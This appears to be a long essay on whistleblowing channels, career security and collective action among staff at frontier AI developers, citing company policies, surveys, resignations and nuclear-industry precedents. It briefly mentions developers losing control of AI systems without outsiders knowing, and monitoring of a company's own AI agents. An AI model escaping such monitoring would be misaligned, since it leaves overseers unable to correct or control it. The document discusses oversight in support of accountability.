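A channel for unwelcome news has to reach someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch that the news would delay. It should let employees stay anonymous but let the recipient write back, because a first report often leaves out something an investigator needs. It also needs a deadline for answering reports, because otherwise a company can bury a report by never answering it. An employee who gets a late or poor answer needs a way to reach the board or a regulator without permission from whoever gave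 it. Staff who have never used the channel have little reason to trust it unless the company publishes how many reports it received and what it did about them. In 2024, the Right to Warn letter asked for an anonymous route to boards and regulators, and SB 53 has required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel since January 2026.

### One concern in two channels

Suppose an engineer learns that her company's system for detecting chatbot misuse has been down since a major release a week ago. Her vice-president wants to repair it next month, after another launch. Karl Koch said he knew of a similar case, in which a frontier developer's monitoring was broken for three to four weeks after a major release. He was speaking in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit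 that advises AI employees and campaigns for their protection.

In a weak channel, the engineer writes to the legal department. A lawyer interviews her and explains that the conversation is privileged and that the privilege belongs to the company, so the company can refuse to reveal in a later lawsuit what she said. He concludes that the outage breaks no law. He also asks the vice-president about it, and since only three people had complained, the vice-president can guess who went to the lawyers. The engineer hears nothing, and when she asks in the third week, the lawyer says he cannot discuss it. The monitoring comes back in the fifth week, and she never learns whether her report made any difference.

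The National Whistleblower Center, quoted in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), warns employees that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass complaints to the government. The Center advises employees to avoid internal channels, especially those that lawyers run.

In a strong channel, the engineer writes through an anonymous line to an ombudsman who reports to a board committee. The ombudsman replies within two days and asks which dashboard shows the outage. He then has an engineer from another team audit five monitoring systems, so that the vice-president cannot tell that anyone complained about one of them. By day seven he has confirmed the outage. The vice-president, who has a week to respond in writing, says that the repair would delay the launch. The engineer appeals to the committee, which orders the repair within three days. The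 policy names the regulator to contact if nobody answers by day 30, though she was free to contact it from the start. The company counts one upheld safety concern in its annual report.

Even if the committee had sided with the vice-president, the engineer would have had the reasons in writing, and the directors could not have claimed later that they hadn't been told.

### The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

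In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026). In December 2025 Anthropic published a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) summarises the whistleblowing policy's terms. Both companies answered a questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which supplies two of the entries for Anthropic below.

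| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could harm customers, other people or society | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (unpublished policies cover other misconduct) |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
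| Who receives reports | Managers, HR, Legal or Compliance for misconduct, and Compliance for safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not settled | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through software from an outside firm, NAVEX |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, acknowledgement in two business days and an update in 30 days, and none for safety concerns | No answer to the institute's question |
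| Reports to authorities | Allowed at any time without telling OpenAI | Protected, according to its answer to the institute |
| Checks and results | No promise to publish results | Promises internal and external reviews, but not publication |

OpenAI's deadlines appear only in the part of its policy about misconduct, so they are less useful than they look, although AIWI welcomed them as a major improvement. They would apply to the engineer's report if her vice-president had intentionally broken a safety policy by leaving the monitoring off, because that counts as misconduct. But if the monitoring system had failed and nobody was hurrying to fix it, she would have an "AI Safety Concern", and OpenAI would promise only to tell her when it had finished its review.

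That review is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy says it is not a formal investigation. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for limiting the review in this way, since compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule researchers on technical matters, and some disagreements would otherwise never end. But a bad decision would pass the review if the right people made it with enough information. Compliance may send a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found no way for an employee to appeal to the committee directly. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October later addressed a public letter to that committee.

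Anthropic's policy sends reports to a specific senior person who knows the subject. In December 2025 that was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. The president, Daniela Amodei, is also a co-founder and is the chief executive's sister. Either might handle a report very well, but neither is independent of management, so a report that the whole leadership had ignored a rule would go to one of the leaders. The policy also covers only concerns about the scaling policy, so it wouldn't help an economist whose study had been shelved. OpenAI's policy covers far more subjects.

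Anonymity is hard to guarantee at either company. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata of messages to its hotline, but the content of a report may identify its author. According to a February 2026 disclosure listed by AIWI, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to find out who had access to the leaked information. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used this tool on hotline reports, and it promises in its policy to respect anonymity, but a nervous employee may still prefer not to rely on that.

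### What the other developers disclose

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, but pointed to Google's general code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered the subject. The procedure it described is the most demanding of any company that responded. The company said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and lets people go to regulators or other outside parties if it misses a deadline. Outsiders cannot check this account against the internal policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch evaluation that ranked Google's whistleblowing system in the bottom three of more than 70 companies.

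OpenAI's answers show why it is important to read the policy itself. The institute asked whether each company's policy protected people who went to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups, after internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "full" protection and added that its policy specifically covered government agencies. The policy it has since published protects reports to public authorities, but it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to outsiders as misconduct, including leaks to the media. Only an appendix on European law says that going to the media may sometimes be protected.

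xAI described a much weaker system. Its unpublished policy covered only violations of law, set no deadlines, and sent internal reports to managers, HR or the legal department. That was before SB 53 took effect, so xAI may have changed it. Meta did not take part, and AIWI found that it had disclosed little more than the existence of a policy.

Microsoft's code of conduct lets staff report problems anonymously and forbids retaliation, but a general code gives little detail on how the company will handle a report about a dangerous model. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found in late 2023 that the company's image generator would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model. He then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the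 letter and never properly explained why. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Microsoft said it had robust internal reporting channels, and it later changed the product. In March 2026, AIWI listed him as still working at Microsoft.

### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, and more than 35 people and organisations have signed it. The campaign rates six developers on openness. A company is at Level 0 if it discloses only that a policy exists, at Level 1 if it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 if it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. The ratings do not measure the quality of a policy, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a bad one.

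When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published a policy. AIWI raised Anthropic's rating in December 2025, which left Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral at the bottom. None of the six has reached Level 2, although AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic comes closest because it has promised to monitor its system and has shared some information about the system's use in a review with METR.

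OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms of its first policy and said it was already revising the policy. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. Another company, which Koch would not name because he still hoped to work with it, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. When Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, whether they would publish their policies, neither responded (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). The Information suggested that OpenAI's update could put pressure on its rivals.

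A reporting procedure, like a blank exit agreement, does not have to contain trade secrets. A company may have a legal reason to withhold it, and employees have a good reason to want it published, because employees and regulators can more easily hold a company to a promise it has published.

### What insiders say

AIWI has surveyed employees of frontier developers, and Koch described early results in the same podcast. AIWI sent separate links for each company through its network and later made a public call for responses. Among respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know it existed. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand or act on a report, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

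Koch did not say how many people answered, so the percentages are hard to use. If 20 people answered the question about policies, 55% would be 11 people, and even with random recruitment the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Recruitment was also not random. People who know an advocacy group for whistleblowers, or who answer its public call, probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do. They may also know more about whistleblowing. If they do, the survey would overstate how many employees know the policy.

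The comments give examples of what deters people from using internal channels. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out who had taken training on the whistleblowing process. If that is true, the company was discouraging people from learning how to use its channel, perhaps without meaning to.

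AIWI is running a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and includes questions about company details that outsiders would struggle to answer. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published results yet.

Employees can also hold back in ordinary conversation. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. A hotline does little about that fear, because the colleagues whose respect they want are in the meeting. Satisfaction surveys can miss concerns too. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Levin (2026) studied a consulting firm where staff rated a subject and then discussed it with an AI interviewer. In 20–41%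 of 44 sessions, depending on the threshold for a favourable rating, someone rated a subject favourably and later voiced a substantial concern about it. How guarded people were depended on how legitimate they thought the exercise was.

Their caution has some basis. AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If the 75% applied to all whistleblowers, those who started internally would suffer retaliation about six times as often as the rest. But the 75% covers only successful cases. If 90% of all whistleblowers started internally, they would suffer retaliation about twice as often. Some difference is expected, since an employer can hardly retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

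Podcast host Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He says he took his worries about the testing to the board and that OpenAI then removed him from the programme. He had first consulted friends in AI safety, so OpenAI may have removed him for that instead. He was also an outside tester, whom a company can drop more easily than an employee.

AIWI has also compared six named cases from AI and technology companies, including those of Gebru, Haugen and Jones. It announced that all six tried internal channels first, but its own case list shows this for only four. The list describes Haugen and the Right to Warn group as going straight to regulators and the public. One of the four, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He later won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI published its account.

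AIWI chose these cases from more than 70 that had become public, so they cannot show how often internal channels fail. They do suggest that most critics whose concerns reach the newspapers raised them internally first. Beri and Baker found the same pattern among the 30 whistleblowers they studied, most of whom had no connection to AI.

### Two procedures from the nuclear industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a formal procedure for disagreements among its staff for more than four decades. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake about safety can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three people who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee proposes candidates for one of the seats. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. When the process ends, the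 employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument and, in September 2014, his appeal. By then the Associated Press had obtained his filing and reported on it. Peck still got a detailed written answer from people who understood the subject, and outside experts could read both sides.

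But the procedure took more than a year, and a developer may replace a model in less time. It also works best for people willing to give their names. Not everyone at the NRC relies on it. In 2016, seven of its engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens over what they considered a serious electrical flaw in nearly all American reactors.

The other example is a company, Northeast Utilities. George Galatis, an engineer there, spent years objecting to how its Millstone plant in Connecticut moved hot fuel into a storage pool. Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut. In October the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. The company also had to pay for an independent monitor, subject to NRC approval, who interviewed workers and reported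 at public meetings.

The new arrangements faced a test in 1997, when managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns. John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka describe what followed in *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* (2001). The company's employee concerns staff found the dismissals improper, the company reversed them, and a group of executives began to review disciplinary decisions. The NRC let one reactor restart in 1998 and ended the monitoring in 1999.

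Most of this would be easy for an AI company to copy. It could give written reasons, publish the file with secrets removed, and let the employee nominate a member of the review panel. It could also have someone outside the management chain check any proposal to dismiss an employee who had recently raised a concern. Such a check would have been useful at OpenAI in October, whichever side was right.

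The NRC's power over Millstone is much harder to reproduce at AI companies. Northeast Utilities was losing large sums while its reactors were idle, and it could not restart them until the commission was satisfied. No American regulator can keep a frontier model offline until the developer's staff trust the company's hotline. Millstone's engineers could also compare the plant's conduct with the terms of its licence, while an AI researcher often has only the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite. A large customer or an insurer could demand an independent monitor, but only if it cared enough to risk losing access to the model.

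### Whether good channels keep problems from the public

A company with an excellent internal channel might hear about every problem early, fix it and tell nobody. Transformer describes such channels as a potential "pressure valve" that makes staff less likely to take their documents elsewhere. This would benefit the company but might leave the public knowing less.

Suppose employees notice 100 serious problems in a year. With a weak internal channel, they report 30, the company fixes 10, and five reach the press. With a strong one, they report 70, the company fixes 50, and two reach the press. The public hears about three fewer problems, but the company fixes 40 more, which is clearly a better result when the problems are ones the company can fix.

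AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. These firms may have fixed problems before anyone was hurt, or they may have kept complaints away from regulators and courts. The first explanation seems likelier to account for most of the difference, because people who are seriously harmed can sue whether or not an employee has used a hotline. But many harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of jobs, have no obvious plaintiff.

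Companies can meet much of the objection by publishing results and leaving employees free to take concerns outside the company at any time. Outside options also give a company a reason to run its internal channel well. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns that the US Justice Department's reward programme may draw reports away from internal channels, because it credits only information the department does not already have. This competition is a problem for employers but mostly useful to the public. It does harm if an employee keeps quiet at work to protect her reward, leaving open a fault that her colleagues could fix quickly.

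The objection is strongest when the public needs the information itself. If a company's economists find that its product is destroying jobs, no engineer can fix the problem. Even if the internal channel worked perfectly and the finding reached the board within a week, the board could decide not to publish it.

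## Career security and the choice to stay or leave

An economist whose finding goes no further than the boardroom can keep arguing inside the company, drop the subject, or resign and say publicly whatever her confidentiality agreement allows. Her choice depends a good deal on her career security, meaning how well she could cope with the losses that criticism might bring. She may lose her income, unvested equity, visa, references, and future work in a field with few large employers. High pay doesn't guarantee career security, because someone who earns $1 million a year and has spent it on a house may be less able to manage without her job than a colleague with half the salary and ten years' savings.

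### Two researchers with the same finding

Suppose two researchers at an American AI company discover that its safety tests miss a serious fault, and both think they could lose their jobs for saying so. The senior one is a US citizen who has made $6 million after tax from selling shares. The junior one is on an H-1B visa and has saved $60,000.

| | Senior researcher | Junior researcher |
|---|---|---|
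| Savings | $6 million | $60,000 |
| Unvested equity she would lose | $4 million | $400,000 |
| That loss as a share of savings and unvested equity | 40% | 87% |
| Yearly spending | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| How long her savings would last | 30 years | 8 months |
| Time to find a new sponsor | Not needed | Usually 60 days |

The senior researcher would lose ten times as much money, but she could live on her savings for decades. The junior researcher has enough savings for eight months, but she may have to leave the country after 60 days. A $100,000 gift from a donor would make her savings last about 21 months but would not extend the 60 days. She also could not live on freelance work, because an H-1B permits work only for the employer that sponsors it. If the company had started sponsoring her for permanent residence, she might have to repeat much of that process with a new employer.

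References also matter more to a junior researcher. Other laboratories know a senior researcher from her papers, but a junior one may depend on the opinion of the manager she has just embarrassed. If she criticises one developer, its rivals may still hire her, but if she calls the whole industry reckless, she may rule out every employer that trains frontier models.

Public critics are therefore likely to be people with savings and a secure right to stay in the country. If junior staff on visas run many of the tests, the public will hear little from some of the people who know the results best.

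### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the choice to stay or leave in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, people can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Managers pay more attention to a complaint if they believe the person making it might leave and they would miss her.

Suppose the two researchers find the same fault, and each asks for a two-week delay to fix the tests, which would cost the company *D* = $10 million. Let *p* be the probability that she resigns if the company refuses, and *L* the cost of losing her. Ignoring the merits of the request, the company gains by agreeing when *pL* > *D*. If the senior researcher has an 80% chance of leaving and would cost $15 million to lose, refusing her has an expected cost of $12 million, so the company agrees to the delay. The company knows that the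 junior researcher can hardly afford to leave. If she has a 5% chance of leaving and would cost $1 million to lose, refusing her has an expected cost of only $50,000, so the company has no financial reason to agree.

A researcher's threat to leave gives her influence only until she leaves. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though it was losing freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most loudly. Government support let it survive the lost revenue.

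Resigning in protest can weaken the position a safety researcher is defending. Suppose a safety team's committee of five votes three to two against releasing risky models. One of the three resigns in protest, and the company replaces her with someone who knew her objections and still wanted the job. The next vote will probably be three to two in favor of release.

Hirschman also saw that people cannot fully leave some organisations, because they have to live with the results. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town that depends on its public schools. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is in an extreme version of this position, since resigning doesn't make her any safer. Hirschman expected such people to stay longer than they otherwise would, and to keep fighting the organisation from outside if they did leave.

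### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in a seven-post thread on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Axios reported that he had been at the company for four months and that employees have to stay for six before any stock vests, so he left before receiving any shares.

He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which probably made it easier to give up his Anthropic equity. It also gave him a financial interest in the outcome, because damage to Anthropic alone might have helped its main rival. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and if governments had responded by slowing both down, his OpenAI shares would presumably have lost value.

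The thread had more than 115 million views within about a day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account, reports that it had 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports an audience of over 100 million people overnight, but X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people was probably lower.

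Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The speaker of New York's City Council, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that one bill before the council, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties AI companies pay after a report.

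Coxon drew attention without disclosing any misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. People paid attention partly because he had given something up. Resigning at a personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, though it only weakly supports his claims.

His exit also encouraged other people to speak. Nolan notes that researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, endorsed the warning. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, Hirschman described exit and voice strengthening each other in this way, when the flight of thousands of people to the West helped prompt those who stayed to protest.

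The effect on Anthropic is less clear. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. paddo concludes that the two had never disagreed about the facts. That goes a little far, since they may well differ on whether a careful company can make the race safer by taking part in it. But if a chief executive already accepts that the danger is real, hearing it from another employee is unlikely to change his mind.

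David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as the models become more capable, according to passages that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

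Coxon was mostly forecasting, while Robinson described how OpenAI worked while he was there, which an insider is better placed to judge. But a claim about culture is hard to check, and it would be more useful to know which of the 12 reports he thinks OpenAI rushed and what it left out. His confidentiality agreement may prevent him from saying. The essay came out two days after the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, though TechCrunch reported no connection.

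Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so when he left, the company lost someone who could compare its latest launch with those of 2023. He had also stayed long enough for most of a typical four-year equity grant to vest. His terms are not public, but vesting equity over several years generally gives a company's most experienced critics a reason to wait before leaving.

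Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her objections in the New York Times. Her case suggests that leaving can help employees who criticise ordinary commercial decisions as well as those worried about catastrophe, though Coxon's warning about extinction drew far more attention.

Two other researchers moved to the evaluator METR. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that week (Benton, 2026). He argues that the public will not support limits on AI while it cannot see what the companies are doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without outsiders ever knowing. Josh Engels came from Google DeepMind's safety team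 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

Researchers who leave an AI company usually lose access to its new models, but those who join an evaluator can keep some of it. Coxon's and Robinson's knowledge will soon be out of date, while Benton and Engels may get to examine future models. They can do so only if the developers give METR access, so they have gone from depending on one employer to depending less closely on several companies.

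### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to leave too. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must win the race because its rivals would be worse.

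Bengio also gave a psychological reason. He wrote that for years he had played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to keep doing it. He saw the same risk in the people he was addressing, and quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues accept that the race will happen and concentrate on making their own part safe.

He is also recruiting such people for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which has new money from Canada and Germany. This gives him an interest in their leaving, but he is also offering some of them another place to work.

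People who stay have several good arguments for doing so. Benton reports that the most common one among his former colleagues is that less conscientious people would replace them. The strength of this argument depends on who the replacement would be. If a safety researcher finds four serious faults a year and her successor would find three, her staying prevents one fault a year. If the company would leave her post empty, her staying prevents all four. The argument is also stronger for one person than for a hundred, because a developer can replace a single tester, but if most of its safety staff left together, it would have to slow down or release models with less testing. Nobody knows which it would do, and Bengio's case depends heavily on the answer.

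Another answer is that only insiders can apply safety measures to the models that matter. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagined a careless developer where about ten employees worry about losing control of its models. Management won't accept burdensome precautions, but these ten could still put easier ones in place, such as better monitoring of the company's own AI agents. If they left, the company would probably not take even those. Joe Carlsmith reasoned similarly when he joined Anthropic. He thought AI might well destroy humanity, but expected to do more good inside the company by working on its model's character.

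Insiders are also the people whistleblower laws protect, and nobody can report a skipped test if everyone who would object to skipping it has left. In 2024, Bengio endorsed the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to let both current and former employees speak. That endorsement is consistent with his advice to leave if he thinks insiders have now had their chance to change the companies and failed. But if enough people took his advice, fewer employees would remain to use the protections he supported.

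These reasons for staying become more persuasive as the company behaves worse, because the more reckless it is, the more it seems to need careful people inside. A researcher who accepts them may therefore never find a reason to leave. Hirschman discussed this problem when writing about the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how the Johnson administration had domesticated its doubters. It let them object at meetings, which eased their consciences, but their objections were so predictable that it could safely ignore them. Hirschman did not conclude that they should all have left, because a government that can do enormous harm most needs sensible people inside during a crisis.

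A researcher can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave. She might decide to resign if the company releases a model that fails its own safety test, or if it rejects three of her written warnings in a year without giving reasons. She could give the list to a friend outside the company who will hold her to it. If managers know about it, the list also makes her threat to leave more credible.

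Bengio's advice seems strongest for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did, because their departure slows the work they object to, if only slightly. It is weakest for people who monitor models or investigate incidents, because the company can carry on for some time without them and the public may not find out what they would have found.

### Whether scarce skills protect critics

AI researchers are often said to have more power over their employers than other workers do. *Researchers United*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, makes this argument. An accomplished AI technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. By the time he wrote, the number had grown, but few people could extend what the best models can do, and standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year.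 He thinks employers have to listen to these researchers because losing them could be fatal to a laboratory. He suggests that they use this power to get a representative on the company's board or to set up a works council, an elected body of employees that management has to consult.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as CEO within five days.

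The threat to leave was highly credible, and it worked. But the employees were defending their chief executive, not criticising him. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. The episode is good evidence that staff can overrule a board when they and the leadership want the same thing, but it doesn't show that staff could make the leadership publish a damaging study.

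The inequality *pL* > *D* helps explain why ethics staff have much less power than model builders. If a model builder leaves, the next model may be late, so *L* is large. An ethics researcher's job often involves finding reasons to delay or change a product. If her departure would save the company money, at least until something goes wrong, *L* is close to zero or even negative, and threatening to leave gives her no leverage.

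Google did not reinstate Timnit Gebru, despite a letter from her colleagues. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members, while the company was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI. Alignment researchers probably have more career security than ethics researchers, because rival laboratories compete to hire them. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, though his skills had not been enough to get his OpenAI team the computing power he said it needed.

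Scarce skills protect a critic's income better than her influence. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak along with two colleagues, even though all three specialized in problems the company calls urgent.

### What AI workers have told researchers

The best-known interview studies of these workers predate most of the events in this section, so they are useful mainly as history. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was preparing a launch, and could not easily express their results in the numbers that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Because company procedures gave them little support, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time, and raising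 a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) studied software engineers more widely, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses and surveillance. Most could easily recognise an ethical problem but struggled to act on it, partly because of their employers' incentives and partly because of their own insecurity, such as money worries or dependence on a visa. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need collective power to resolve ethical problems, not just training to spot them.

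Neither study used a random sample, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. Both also cover a wider group than the staff of frontier developers, who are generally richer. The newer evidence, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey and the study of silence in meetings that Mousicos described, is consistent with both studies but limited. Wealth does little to reduce silence in meetings, because a researcher with $6 million can still fear looking foolish in front of people she admires.

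### Acting together

Employees with little career security can gain some by acting together. Suppose 300 junior researchers jointly request a delay that would cost the company $10 million. If each has a 5% chance of resigning over a refusal, and each resignation would cost $1 million, refusing has an expected cost of $15 million. That is more than the cost of the delay, although the company could safely ignore the same request from any one of them.

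Joint action also spreads the risk of punishment. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss three people over a letter and picks them at random. Each signer has a 23% chance of losing her job if the letter has 13 names, but under 1% if it has 394. In practice, companies are more likely to go after the organisers, so a long list of names protects people who sign late better than those who start the letter.

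Someone still has to be the first to sign a letter. If 400 employees would each sign only once 200 others had, the letter could end up with no names. An organiser can avoid this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only when there are enough.

The largest example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which employees of frontier developers ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but not to impose an immediate pause. The organisers verified the signers' identities. The statement appeared on 28 July with 1,134 names (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so the organisers had probably gathered most of them beforehand. The total later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394.

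Signing took little courage at most of these companies. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement, and that both companies publicly supported it. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her employer. The statement is good evidence of what the signers believe, but it does little to show that they could safely oppose their companies. Meta was a better test because Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly against such ideas on the same day. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, had signed, but a chief scientist is about as secure as an employee can be.

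Even with this support, only about 9% of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees signed. The figure doesn't show how many of the others were afraid to sign, because some may have disagreed with the statement, thought it too weak, or never seen it.

Official support also made it easy for critics to question the companies' motives. Huxiu reports that some academics and practitioners suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour. Hubinger's post later drew similar suspicion.

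An earlier letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, carried more risk. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed it in February 2026, urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Signers could withhold their names from the public. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. The letter may have helped to secure those limits, but it did not get the companies to act together.

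In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The letter and the resignations probably reinforced each other, as Hirschman would have expected. But in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted work. A company has less of an excuse to dismiss employees who only sign a letter.

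American labour law forbids most private employers from punishing employees for acting together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. But it excludes supervisors and managers, and it generally does not cover protests about what the company makes or whom it sells to. Researchers might therefore have a claim if they were punished for jointly complaining that unclear rules put their jobs at risk when they talk to evaluators, but probably not if they were punished for jointly asking the company to slow down.

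Benton points out that AI developers who restrained themselves together would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which bans many agreements between competitors. This is one practical reason for employees of several companies to address a joint statement to the government, as *Pacing the Frontier* does, rather than to their own managers.

Researchers may not keep this bargaining power for long. According to the statement, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, losing 300 researchers will set them back much less, so those researchers will have much less influence when they threaten to resign. Employees who want a lasting right to publish or a seat on the board would do better to ask before then.

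## Who pays for critical research and who controls access

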